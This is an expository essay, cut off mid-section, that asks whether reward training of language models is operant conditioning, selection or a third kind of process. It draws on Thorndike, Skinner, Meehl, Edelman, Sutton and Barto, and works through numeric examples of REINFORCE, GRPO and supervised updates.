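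But Dennett thought the behaviourists' version of the law of effect was too weak. People and monkeys often work out what to do without trying it first, and reward can't strengthen an action that has never occurred. Behaviourists tended to defend the law by assuming, usually without evidence, that the animal must once have earned a reward for something similar.

Dennett's solution was to move the selection inside the animal, as in the Popperian creatures of his later tower. Suppose some animals are born with an "inner environment", a part of the brain that makes some potential actions more likely before the animal performs them. Animals in which this part favours bad actions will tend to die, while the lucky few in which it mostly favours good ones will do better. Natural selection can therefore produce an inner selector without any foresight, and experience can then improve that selector.

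He then tried to show that all genuine learning involves generating and testing. When a system learns, it acquires a new design, and the information in that design must come from somewhere. The system hasn't learned if all the information comes from outside, as when a programmer rewires a machine, or if the old design already guaranteed the new one. In every other case, something arbitrary helped to determine the new design, and arbitrary contributions will improve a design more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones.

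The weak point in Dennett's argument is the word "arbitrary". He applied it to whatever reaches the learner from outside, because the learner's design doesn't determine what will arrive. But what arrives may still be a reliable guide to the world, as Pavlov's bell was to food. The dog must ignore other sounds, which we could call selection among stimuli, but it isn't generating candidates and testing them. Dennett's argument establishes that learning needs some standard for what to retain, but not that the learner must generate the candidates.

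### Whether behaviours can reproduce

Even if trial-and-error learning involves a selective process, it may not be selection in the biologist's sense, most obviously because behaviours don't have offspring. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, points out that individuals behave, reproduce and die, but behaviours don't. He objects that an earlier theory by William Baum, which treats one set of behaviours as the parents of a later set, doesn't fully explain how the parents produce their offspring.

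Selectionists can answer that recurrence is enough for selection. Every lever press is over in a moment, whether or not food follows, so an unsuccessful response dies out "by failing to reproduce", as Dennett put it, rather than by being killed. Here, failing to reproduce means only that the response stops happening. Darwin didn't know how organisms pass on their traits, and his theory needed only the fact that traits reappear.

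However, Darwin did know that offspring come from parents. Lever presses don't seem to descend from earlier presses, since the rat's nervous system produces them all, much as a baker makes every loaf. A baker who makes more of the kinds that sold well yesterday changes the mix of bread in the shop, but today's loaves don't descend from yesterday's. Unlike a loaf, though, the press that comes just before the food leaves a trace in the nervous system, and the food acts on that trace, so the earlier press helps to cause later ones. This is a weak form of parenthood, perhaps comparable to Godfrey-Smith's dubious case of the prion.

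Borgstede avoids the problem by keeping individuals as the units. He starts from the Price equation, whose transmission term contains every change that happens within individuals. He treats an animal as its own offspring, and then applies the Price equation a second time, inside that term, to the different episodes in the animal's life. The result is:

change in average behaviour = reinforcing power × Cov(reward, behaviour) + other changes

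The reinforcing power is the slope of evolutionary fitness against the reward. Suppose a bird spends 20 per cent of one morning at a berry bush and finds 10 berries, then spends 60 per cent of the next morning there and finds 30. The covariance between its share of time at the bush and the number of berries is 2. If we take a reinforcing power of 0.01, set the bird's overall fitness to 1 and ignore other changes, the formula predicts that its average share of time at the bush will rise from 40 to 42 per cent.

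Borgstede's use of the Price equation gives selection within an animal's lifetime a clear meaning, with episodes as the variants and reward standing in for fitness. But the equation holds for any change in an average, so the psychological content comes from Borgstede's further assumption that animals adjust their behaviour in line with the covariance between behaviour and reward.

The two processes may also differ in their causes. The psychologist José Burgos, as Borgstede reports, finds the analogy misleading because natural selection acts on the mechanisms of learning themselves. That alone doesn't show that conditioning works differently, since evolution also produced the immune system, which seems to work by selection. But it does count against taking Skinner's thesis literally. Food rewards a rat because its ancestors did better if they found food rewarding. The rat's reward system is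 an inherited stand-in for survival, and it can be wrong. Rats will work for saccharin, for example, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them. Natural selection has no stand-in that could be wrong, because it consists of some organisms leaving more offspring than others.

Selectionists disagree about how literally reinforcement is a kind of selection. In Borgstede's summary, Skinner saw learning and evolution as two instances of one causal principle, while McDowell regards them as a single process that repeats on different scales. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes McDowell's and Baum's models more cautiously, as treating an animal's alternative behaviours *analogously* to members of a population. The cautious wording seems right. Conditioning changes the make-up of a varied set of behaviours because some recur more than others, and on a broad definition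 that is selection. On Godfrey-Smith's stricter definition, which requires reproduction, it is at best a marginal case.

### What reinforcement selects for

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that Darwin's and Skinner's theories have the same structure, and argued that both fail for the same reason. If every small dark moving thing in a frog's pond is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies will catch the same meals and leave the same number of young as a frog that snaps at small dark things. A human breeder could intend to select for one of these traits rather than the other, but nature has no intentions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concluded that neither natural selection nor reinforcement can favour one of two properties that always occur together.

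The usual answer relies on a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984. Imagine a toy with balls of several sizes and a sieve inside, in which all the smallest balls happen to be green. When a child shakes it, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. This is a causal fact that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and we could check it by painting the balls different colors.

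Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that such claims need general laws about which traits succeed, and that biology has none because a trait's value depends so much on its setting. But we can find out why birds eat green beetles on brown soil by dyeing some of the beetles and watching which ones the birds eat, without needing a general law about colour.

The answer works whenever the two properties have different effects. It works less well for the frog, because flies feed the frog and dark specks trigger its tongue, so both properties play a causal role. There may be no further fact about which one evolution selected for. This limits how finely we can describe the result, but it is no reason to deny that selection occurred.

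In 1961, the psychologist George Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, but not at a white circle on a green one. He then showed them the shapes and colours separately. One bird pecked mainly at the red key, and the other mainly at the triangle. Both had earned food for pecking at the same combination, so the rewards alone didn't determine what each bird learned. Staddon and Simmelhag would look for the difference in the principles of variation, which here means whatever each bird tended to notice before training.

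### The population of behaviours in a network

Skinner said that selection by consequences occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things". Training a neural network by reinforcement learning is selection in this sense only if there is a population of behaviours to select from, which might be found in at least two places.

McDowell's population consists of *potential* behaviours, from which the animal draws each action. In the three-answer example, its counterpart is the set of probabilities the model gives the answers, which the network doesn't store as a list. The sampled answers are a more obvious candidate because they vary and earn different rewards, but like lever presses, they are over once the model has produced them.

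A population of behaviours may not need to be stored as a list, however. Riley (2022), in *Approximating McDowell’s Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks*, built two networks that encode the population in the strengths of their connections. The rules for changing the connections approximate McDowell's selection, recombination and mutation. The networks at first diverged from McDowell's model when tested against twelve quantitative findings about behaviour. Riley traced important features of the model's behaviour to genetic drift, the random change that occurs in a finite population even without selection. When Riley added a little reinforcement at every step, regardless of what the network had done, one of the networks came to behave much like McDowell's model.

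So a single set of connections can act approximately like a breeding population. But Riley designed the update rules to imitate one, and policy gradient methods were not designed that way. Because different prompts share the same parameters, a step that makes B more common for one prompt can change many other "populations" at once. In McDowell's program, a reward changes only the population that produced the behaviour.

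Pretraining fits Skinner's view less well, because the model emits no behaviour for a consequence to select. Donahoe's version of selection might still apply, if the network's connections are the variants and the text strengthens some and weakens others. But gradient descent calculates the change to each connection rather than strengthening those that were active before a success.

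## The view that reward training is operant conditioning

Computer scientists took the central idea of reinforcement learning from the psychology of animal learning. This history is the first argument for calling reward training operant conditioning, although processes with a common origin may work differently.

### From puzzle boxes to REINFORCE

In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open with a simple action, such as pulling a string. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to open the door. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out, and a cat that had needed 300 seconds to escape might need only six or seven.

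Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) summed up such results in the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

Alan Turing described a machine on similar lines in 1948. It would fill gaps in its instructions at random, cancel these tentative entries after a "pain" signal and make them permanent after a "pleasure" signal. In the early 1980s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton helped revive the idea and turn it into a branch of computer science.

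In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) then connected trial-and-error learning with gradients. He described a family of learning rules, which he named REINFORCE, for networks with random outputs. The family includes one of Barto's earlier rules and a rule that uses Sutton's idea of comparing each reward with recent rewards.

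### Deriving the update

Suppose a model gives answer *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and that answer earns a reward *r*(*a*). The expected reward is Σ*p*(*a*)*r*(*a*). Nudging a parameter changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so:

slope of expected reward = Σ *r*(*a*) × slope of *p*(*a*)

A language model has far too many possible answers for a program to score them all. But the slope of a logarithm, ln *p*, is the slope of *p* divided by *p*, so we can rewrite the sum as:

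slope of expected reward = Σ *p*(*a*) × *r*(*a*) × slope of ln *p*(*a*)

This is an average over the answers the model itself would give, so a program can estimate it by sampling answers. The update after each sampled answer is:

change in parameter = learning rate × reward × slope of ln *p*(answer given)

Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the direction to change the weights to make the sampled answer more probable. The reward only multiplies that change.

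In the three-answer example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only B earns a reward. Suppose the network has an adjustable score for each answer. Raising B's score raises ln *p*(B) at a rate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while raising the scores of A and C lowers ln *p*(B) at rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Sampling B therefore changes the three scores by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, each multiplied by the learning rate. Sampling A or C changes none of the scores, because the update is multiplied by a reward of zero.

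Most methods subtract a baseline from the reward. The expected reward here, 0.3, is a natural choice.

| Answer sampled | How often | Changes to A, B and C without a baseline | Changes with a baseline of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0, 0, 0 | −0.15, +0.09, +0.06 |
| B | 30% | −0.5, +0.7, −0.2 | −0.35, +0.49, −0.14 |
| C | 20% | 0, 0, 0 | +0.15, +0.09, −0.24 |
| Average | | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 |

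When A is sampled, its reward is below the baseline, so A's score falls and the scores of B and C rise. B's score rises more than C's only because B was already more probable. If C had been the right answer, sampling A with the same baseline would have produced the same changes.

The averages are the same because any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer cancels out. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update follows the gradient of the expected reward, but his proof gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another. In simulations, though, comparing rewards with an adaptive baseline could greatly speed up learning.

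We can see why by changing the example so that A earns 0.5. Without a baseline, sampling A now raises A's score by 0.25 and lowers B's by 0.15, although B is the better answer. A long run of As could make B so rare that the model seldom tries it again. With the expected reward, now 0.55, as the baseline, sampling A slightly lowers A's score. Williams noted that even when the updates favour the best action on average, the simplest rules always have some chance of settling permanently on a worse one.

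### From human preferences to GRPO

Researchers began applying these methods to language models once they had a way to score text. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), in early work they trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to improve continuations and summaries. The usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far one batch can change the model. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and uses those predictions as a baseline.

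GRPO, which DeepSeek developed, does without the critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose eight samples contain four As, two Bs and two Cs. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for each B and about −0.58 for each A or C. The scores of A, B and C move by about −0.29, +0.43 and −0.14, averaged over the group. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

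GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far a batch pushes a probability. With a 20 per cent limit, a batch stops pushing B's probability up once it has risen from 0.3 to 0.36. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the GRPO gradient step by step from the general policy gradient formula, so GRPO descends from REINFORCE mathematically as well as historically.

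Developers still used GRPO and close variants of it in 2026. DeepSeek trained separate experts for its V4 models with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combined their abilities by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the training method for Kimi K2, another large model. This method compares each reward with the mean. *APPO* (2026) lists variants from ByteDance and MiniMax, both meant to make training more stable.

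One popular method, Direct Preference Optimization, departs from this line. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The model being trained need not have written either answer.

### What reward training shares with conditioning

Reward training closely resembles operant conditioning at the level of behaviour. The model produces an answer that nobody supplied, and the reward depends on that answer. Answers that do better than the baseline become more frequent, and the rest become less frequent. This is almost exactly the law of effect, which includes the weakening of unsuccessful responses.

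The baseline also has a counterpart in the brain. In mammals, bursts of activity in dopamine-releasing cells seem to signal how far a reward differs from what the animal expected, rather than the size of the reward.

Psychologists use the term stimulus control for behaviour that depends on the situation, such as a pigeon pecking a key only when the key is lit. A model's prompt can play the same role as the light. If a scorer rewards brief replies to greetings and worked solutions to maths problems, the model can learn to match the type of reply to the type of prompt.

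Engineers also use shaping, which means rewarding rough approximations to a behaviour that is too rare to reward directly. Skinner wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping at a wooden ball, but the bird never swiped. He began by rewarding anything resembling a swipe, even a look at the ball, and within minutes the bird was knocking the ball around the box. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a GRPO run with a mild form of shaping, in which a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a properly formatted one received 0.1.

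This run also departs from Thorndike's law, under which greater satisfaction strengthens a response more. Suppose none of the eight answers to a prompt is correct, but four have the right format. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if all eight had the right format and four were correct. A reward difference of 0.1 for format therefore produces the same advantages as a difference of 1 for correctness. This wouldn't happen with a method that only subtracts the mean.

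### What it doesn't share

Food strengthens a rat's behaviour only if the rat is hungry. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) therefore includes a schedule of deprivation in the description of a reinforcer, such as sunflower seeds for a rat that hasn't eaten for 23 hours. A network has no such schedule. In GRPO, rewards do stop having any effect once every answer in a group receives one, which looks like satiety. But this happens because the answers no longer differ in reward. Earlier rewards, however many, wouldn't weaken the next one in a group where only some answers are rewarded.

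Animals are also sensitive to the delay between an action and its reward. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turned a button. He expected the cat to learn the first fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last. In GRPO with a single score at the end, by contrast, every token in an answer receives the same credit, however far it is from the end. *Inverse Reasoning Models* describes a run that allowed up to 600 tokens of reasoning, in which the first token of an answer would get the same credit as the last.

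This removes the problem of delay, but a correct answer may contain a pointless detour, and the update strengthens the detour along with everything else. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, lists this difficulty in crediting particular tokens as one of GRPO's main limitations. Over many samples, the effects on detours partly cancel out if detours are as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

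The methods also differ in how the reward changes the learner internally. Williams considered networks in which every unit behaves randomly and receives the same reward signal. The learning rule adjusts each unit according to how its activity correlates with the reward, and makes no use of how the units are connected. He contrasted this with backpropagation, which calculates how a change in one unit affects the others, and showed how to combine the two. If only the output is random, the combined method needs to correlate only the output with the reward, and backpropagation calculates the changes inside the network.

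Reward training of language models combines trial and error with gradient calculation. The training program has no derivative of the scorer, so it has to try answers and see how they score. But once it has an answer, it calculates exactly how each of the model's billions of parameters affected that answer's probability. There is no evidence that food changes a rat's brain so precisely.

Finally, many reward-training runs penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it was before reward training. In the three-answer example, suppose the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 1. The best compromise between reward and penalty then gives B a probability of about 0.54 instead of 1, and leaves A and C in their original ratio of 5 to 2. With a weight of 0.1, B's probability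 would exceed 0.999. An animal trainer has no comparable way to keep a dog's behaviour close to its untrained habits while rewarding new ones.

The penalty isn't essential, however. The run in *Inverse Reasoning Models* set the penalty's weight to zero. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, keeps a fixed reference, while Kimi K2's developers reset the reference during training, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, so the model can move further from its starting point.

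Despite these differences, reward training is still operant conditioning under the definition in the first section, which requires only that consequences change how often the learner does something in similar situations. But the differences limit what we can borrow from animal psychology. Findings about hunger or delayed food depend on how animals are built, and we have no reason to expect them in a network that is built differently.

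### The dispute over dog biscuits

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post on an AI safety forum, objects to a popular explanation of reward training. In this explanation, a model learns to seek reward as a dog that likes biscuits learns to sit for them. But the model never receives a score. A separate program scores its answers and uses the scores to change the model's parameters.

The post instead compares reward training to selective breeding. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. Eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog was ever given a biscuit. The post recommends thinking of reward as a way of selecting parameters, not as an incentive.

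This correctly describes the mechanics of an ordinary training run. When the model answers B, the program multiplies an update by 1 and applies it, and the number 1 isn't among the network's inputs. But the breeding analogy introduces an error, because it requires 100 dogs and a training run changes a single network.

The biscuit analogy also holds if we compare a network's parameters to the connections between the dog's nerve cells. The biscuit's taste sets off signals in the brain that alter those connections, but the connections don't receive the biscuit, just as the parameters don't receive a reward. Unlike the network, the dog also experiences eating the biscuit, which it can remember and look forward to. Dog training therefore probably both directly strengthens what the dog just did and leads it to expect food.

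The post's objection applies only to the expectation. Skinner defined a reinforcer by its power to change behaviour, without mentioning what the animal likes or wants, so his account fits a learner that never perceives its reward. People who say that a model is "trying to get reward" add a claim that conditioning doesn't require.

Engineers can also give a network information about its rewards. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and which lever gives a reward sometimes changes. Without information about past rewards, the network will keep choosing the old lever until further training slowly reverses the habit. If it receives its recent rewards as inputs, it can learn to switch after a few failures, and the switch itself requires no change to its parameters. A language model that runs its own code and reads the test results similarly gets evidence about its score before it finishes.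 Having this evidence doesn't settle whether reward becomes one of the model's goals.

### Meehl's problem of circularity

Defining a reinforcer by its effects created a problem for psychologists. If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens the behaviour before it, then the law that reinforcers strengthen behaviour seems to be true by definition, and saying that someone learned because he was reinforced would not explain why he learned.

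Meehl answered with a story about a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze that gradually comes to turn right every time. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo across the campus and a cup of sunflower seeds. By changing these one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter. He then discovers that seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling.

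So the Martian can use one experiment to identify a reinforcer and then predict the results of others. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect is the general claim that anything which reinforces one learnable response will reinforce all the others. Unlike a definition, it could turn out to be false. Meehl acknowledged some awkward cases. For example, it is nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box.

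Reward training avoids the circle in a different way. An engineer decides before training that B will receive a reward of 1, so we know what the reward is without checking whether B becomes more common. But the law of effect then follows from the update rule, as Williams proved, and is no longer a discovery about the learner. If the engineer reversed the sign of the learning rate, the same rewards would weaken the answers that received them.

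A reward therefore doesn't always reinforce. In GRPO, the reinforcer is a score above the mean for the group of answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers in a group earn 1, none becomes more frequent, so on Skinner's definition those rewards reinforced nothing. An answer that earns 0.5 when the group's mean is 0.7 becomes *less* frequent. A user's thumbs-up doesn't reinforce an answer either if the model's parameters are frozen, unless a developer later trains on that feedback.

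Mathematically, a small enough step will make a well-scored answer more probable, but it also changes the model's answers to other prompts, and the Martian would still have to find out how. A model rewarded for both correctness and format might have become better at solving the problems, at laying out its answers, or at something else that happened to accompany both. To tell which, an experimenter would have to vary these separately, much as the Martian did with the wall and the seeds.

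### Why pretraining fits badly

Meehl also formulated a Strong Law of Effect, which says that learning strengthens responses *only* through a reinforcer. He thought it was rash to go that far, and pretraining seems to be a clear exception, since the model emits no response that a reinforcer could follow.

The size of the loss plays no part in the update when a model is trained to predict text. This is a difficulty for a defender of the conditioning view, who could treat each prediction as a response and the loss as a punishment. When the text contains B, the loss is 1.20, and a gradient step moves the scores of A, B and C in proportion to −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. We can calculate these changes from the probabilities alone, so adding 100 to the loss would not alter them. Adding 100 to the reward in REINFORCE without adjusting the baseline would greatly change the update, because the reward is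 a multiplier.

These three changes are the same ones REINFORCE produces when the model samples B and earns a reward of 1. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* presents the supervised fine-tuning loss, which has the same form as the pretraining loss, alongside the GRPO objective. Both depend on the probabilities of tokens in a sequence. This suggests a better defence, that pretraining is reinforcement with a constant reward of 1 for whatever the text contains.

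This works algebraically, but the model would have answered B only 30 per cent of the time, whereas in pretraining the text supplies B every time. Pretraining is like making a dog sit by pushing its hindquarters to the floor. The dog may learn from this, but not from the consequences of something it did.

We could turn pretraining into real conditioning by having the model guess each token and rewarding it for matching the text. It would then learn about B only when it happened to guess B, and the average update would be 30 per cent as large. A reward of 1 ÷ *p*(B), or about 3.33, for each correct guess would restore the original average. That would be a strange reward, since its size would depend on how unlikely the model was to guess correctly, and it would give a much noisier estimate of the average update, which pretraining calculates directly.

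Another of Thorndike's laws, the law of exercise, fits pretraining better. Under this law, a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation the more often the two occur together, even if the result is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Pretraining also depends on repetition without reward. Suppose B follows a certain phrase 30 per cent of the time in the training text. B's score rises by 0.7 when it does and falls by 0.3 when it doesn't, so on average the score doesn't change. Pretraining thus tends to reproduce how often things occur, whereas rewarding B pushes its probability towards 1. But the law of exercise is about responses the animal makes, and it isn't the part of Thorndike's theory that became operant conditioning.

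Whether training counts as conditioning depends on more than the loss function. One method in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) sampled four answers to each prompt, discarded the failures and applied a supervised update to the successes. In the three-answer example, a sampled B would move the scores of A, B and C by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, and a sampled A or C would have no effect, as in REINFORCE without a baseline. The update is the same as in pretraining, but the procedure counts as conditioning because the model wrote the text and the program trained on it only if it succeeded.

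## The view that following a gradient is a third kind of process

Rewarding a model's guess can produce the same update as training it on a piece of text. People who think gradient descent is neither Darwinian nor Skinnerian stress that the information in the update came from a judgment of the model's own answer in the first case and from the text in the second. Biologists drew much the same distinction in a dispute about antibodies, using the terms "selective" and "instructive", which Godfrey-Smith applies to animal learning.

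### Selection and instruction in the immune system

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, its antigen. Animals can make antibodies even against artificial chemicals. *The Immune System* notes that this made it hard to believe that animals inherit each antibody separately. Many immunologists therefore thought that a cell used the antigen as a template and shaped a new antibody to fit it.

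In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed instead that the body contains many different antibodies before the antigen arrives. The antigen binds to the few that happen to fit, and the body then makes more of those. Others soon proposed that selection acts on the cells that make the antibodies rather than on the antibodies themselves, and biologists accept this version today.

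*Genes and Antibodies* (Lederberg, 1959) distinguishes instructive from selective theories by where the information about an antibody's shape comes from. In an instructive theory it comes from the antigen, whereas in a selective theory the organism already has it and the antigen only triggers its use. Suppose antibodies come in shapes A, B and C, and an antigen fits only B. An animal with no B antibodies could still learn to make them if the instructive theory were true, but it can't if the selective theory is true.

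In a 1967 essay on antibodies and learning, Jerne pointed out that biologists had mistaken selection for instruction before. They had first explained the adaptation of species and drug resistance in bacteria by some kind of instruction from the environment, and had later found selection in both cases. He asked whether the same might happen with learning in the brain. This history doesn't tell us much about neural networks, because immunologists had to infer a hidden mechanism, whereas anyone with the training code can read how a network changes.

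### Edelman, Changeux and Crick on the brain

In *Neural Darwinism*, Gerald Edelman (1993) proposes that two rounds of selection shape the brain. Before birth and for some time after, nerve cells divide, migrate, connect and die in a partly random way. This gives each brain its own varied stock of "neuronal groups", each containing hundreds or thousands of strongly connected cells. Experience then strengthens the connections that produce useful responses and weakens others.

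Edelman argued against the idea that the brain is a computer reading already labelled information from the world. He noted that the brain's finest wiring differs between individuals, and that pigeons shown a few photographs of fish can respond correctly to many new ones. These observations are good evidence against a fixed program, but neither shows that the brain learns by selection, because a network trained by gradient descent also starts with random connections and can recognise new examples.

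The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a related theory in which the young brain grows more connections than it needs, activity stabilises some of them, and the rest disappear. He also suggested that the adult brain spontaneously produces many short-lived patterns of activity and stores the ones that match sensory input.

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, told an audience in San Diego that Edelman's book made misleading claims for itself, according to The Scientist's *University Briefs*. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, quote his more detailed objections. Crick accepted that strengthening a connection could count as selection, like an increase in the number of one type of immune cell. But he observed that "synaptic selection" would then describe almost every theory of neural networks.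 In Edelman's simulation of the part of the brain that handles touch, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change too extreme to describe as selecting groups, and suggested "group formation" instead.

Both objections apply to gradient descent. If selection means only that some connections grow stronger, training is selection, but so is nearly any other way of changing a network. And if a structure in the trained network didn't exist at the start, it is misleading to say that training selected it.

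Fernando and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "selection". Price wanted his equation to cover even the choice of a radio station by turning a dial, and in that broad sense Edelman's neuronal groups do undergo selection. But the biologist John Maynard Smith's stricter definition, like Godfrey-Smith's, requires units that make copies of themselves, and neuronal groups don't. Fernando and colleagues therefore conclude that Edelman's theory isn't really Darwinian. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that the theory describes only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution goes through many.

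They also compare the search for good solutions in these theories to "stochastic gradient ascent", a phrase they take from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. Seung imagined a "hedonistic synapse", a connection between nerve cells that releases its chemical signal at random. Reward after a release makes later releases more likely, and reward after a failure to release makes them less likely. On average, these changes move the synapse up the gradient of reward.

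The hedonistic synapse therefore follows a gradient, but it finds the slope by trial and error, sometimes releasing neurotransmitter and sometimes not. So following a gradient can't be what makes training a third kind of process. A better version of the view is that training is different because backpropagation calculates the gradient without having to try alternatives.

### Sutton and Barto's classification

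The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) classifies learning processes by two properties. A process is selectional if it tries alternatives and compares their consequences, and associative if it connects what it finds to particular situations.

| Process | Selectional | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Yes | No |
| Supervised learning | No | Yes |
| Law of effect | Yes | Yes |

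They explain that supervised learning isn't selectional because it relies on "instructions that directly tell the agent how to change its ...". Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning belong in this row, while reward training belongs with the law of effect.

A machine that Donald Michie described in the early 1960s combined the two properties. It played noughts and crosses with a matchbox for each position and a bead colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator drew a random bead from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used if the machine had won, or removed beads from them if it had lost. Drawing beads and judging the outcome made the process selectional, and keeping a separate box for each position made it associative. If an expert had put beads for the best move into each box, the process would still have been associative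 but not selectional.

The entry for natural selection is the most debatable, and the book qualifies it with "at least as it is commonly understood". Natural selection has produced chicks that peck at grain, which connects a response to a situation. But it doesn't keep a separate record for each situation, as the matchboxes do, because the whole chick survives or dies, with all its responses.

A system can learn the same task from either type of feedback. In 1964, Widrow and Smith trained a system to balance a pole on a cart using instruction from a teacher that could already do it. Michie and Chambers later gave their system only a signal of failure, when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, so it had to discover which pushes worked.

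Sutton and Barto think many researchers have confused reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Some pioneers of neural networks wrote about rewards and punishments although their systems learned from correct answers, and some later textbooks described such learning as "trial and error" because it uses errors. But the errors in supervised learning are measured differences between the network's output and an answer somebody supplied, rather than the failed attempts that "trial and error" refers to.

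Animals may learn in both ways. In a 1929 experiment, rats explored a maze without food and seemed to learn little. When the experimenter put food in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had been finding food there from the start. The psychologist Edward Tolman explained such results by saying that the animals had learned which place follows which, and so had a map they could use once there was something to find. Sutton and Barto classify this kind of learning as supervised, with the next place as the label.

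Pretraining has the same form, with the next token as the label, so it is closer to Tolman's account of learning than to Skinner's. The likeness is incomplete because the movements of Tolman's rats determined what they saw next, while the text in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts.

### Learning from an answer the model never gave

In the three-answer example, when the text contains B, a supervised step with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, as in the previous section.

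To find the new probabilities, we multiply each old one by *e* raised to the change in its score:

A: 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.303

B: 0.3 × e^(0.7) ≈ 0.604

C: 0.2 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.164

Dividing by their total, 1.071, gives 0.283, 0.564 and 0.153. The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.57 without the model having sampled B or any other answer.

In reward training, if only B earns a reward of 1, the average changes are −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06, as derived in the previous section. This is the supervised update multiplied by 0.3, the chance that the model tries B, because reward training follows the gradient of B's probability, whereas supervised training follows the gradient of its logarithm. With the same learning rate, this average update would give new probabilities of about 0.435, 0.374 and 0.190.

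For a single prompt with one right answer, the two methods move the scores in the same direction on average. They are more alike than the contrast between selection and instruction suggests, and the direction alone doesn't show whether the model tried B or was given it.

When a batch contains several prompts, supervised training and reward training can move the network's shared parameters in quite different directions, because they weight the prompts differently. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 for an easy prompt and 0.01 for a hard one. Supervised training pushes up the right answer's score by 0.1 for the easy prompt and 0.99 for the hard one, about ten times as much for the hard prompt. Reward training pushes it up by an average of 0.09 for the easy prompt and 0.0099 for the hard one, about nine times as much for the easy prompt. GRPO reduces this imbalance by dividing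 by the standard deviation of the rewards. With very large groups of answers, the pushes would be about 0.3 for the easy prompt and 0.1 for the hard one, which still favours the easy prompt.

The methods also differ when a question has more than one right answer. If B and C are both correct but the training text contains B, supervised training lowers C's score by 0.2, just as if C were wrong. On average, reward training raises B's score by 0.15 and C's by 0.10, and lowers A's by 0.25. An instructed model learns to reproduce the answers in its text, so C's score recovers only if other texts contain C.

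Some methods, such as on-policy distillation, fall between the two. The model makes an attempt, as in conditioning, but the teacher model's probabilities can show how the score of every token should change, including tokens the model didn't write.

### Finding the effect of a change without making it

Knowing that the right answer is B doesn't determine how to change each of a network's billions of parameters. This is a version of what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called the credit-assignment problem: how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. The case for a third kind of process depends mainly on how backpropagation solves this problem for a network's parameters.

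A network with two parameters is enough to show the method. It multiplies its input by *u* and then multiplies the result by *v*. With an input of 1, *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, it outputs 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1, and the slope of the error with respect to the output is 2. Backpropagation works backwards from this slope. It multiplies the slope by 2, the number that reached *v*, to get a slope of 4 for *v*. It multiplies the same slope by 3, the value of *v*, to get a slope of 6 for *u*.

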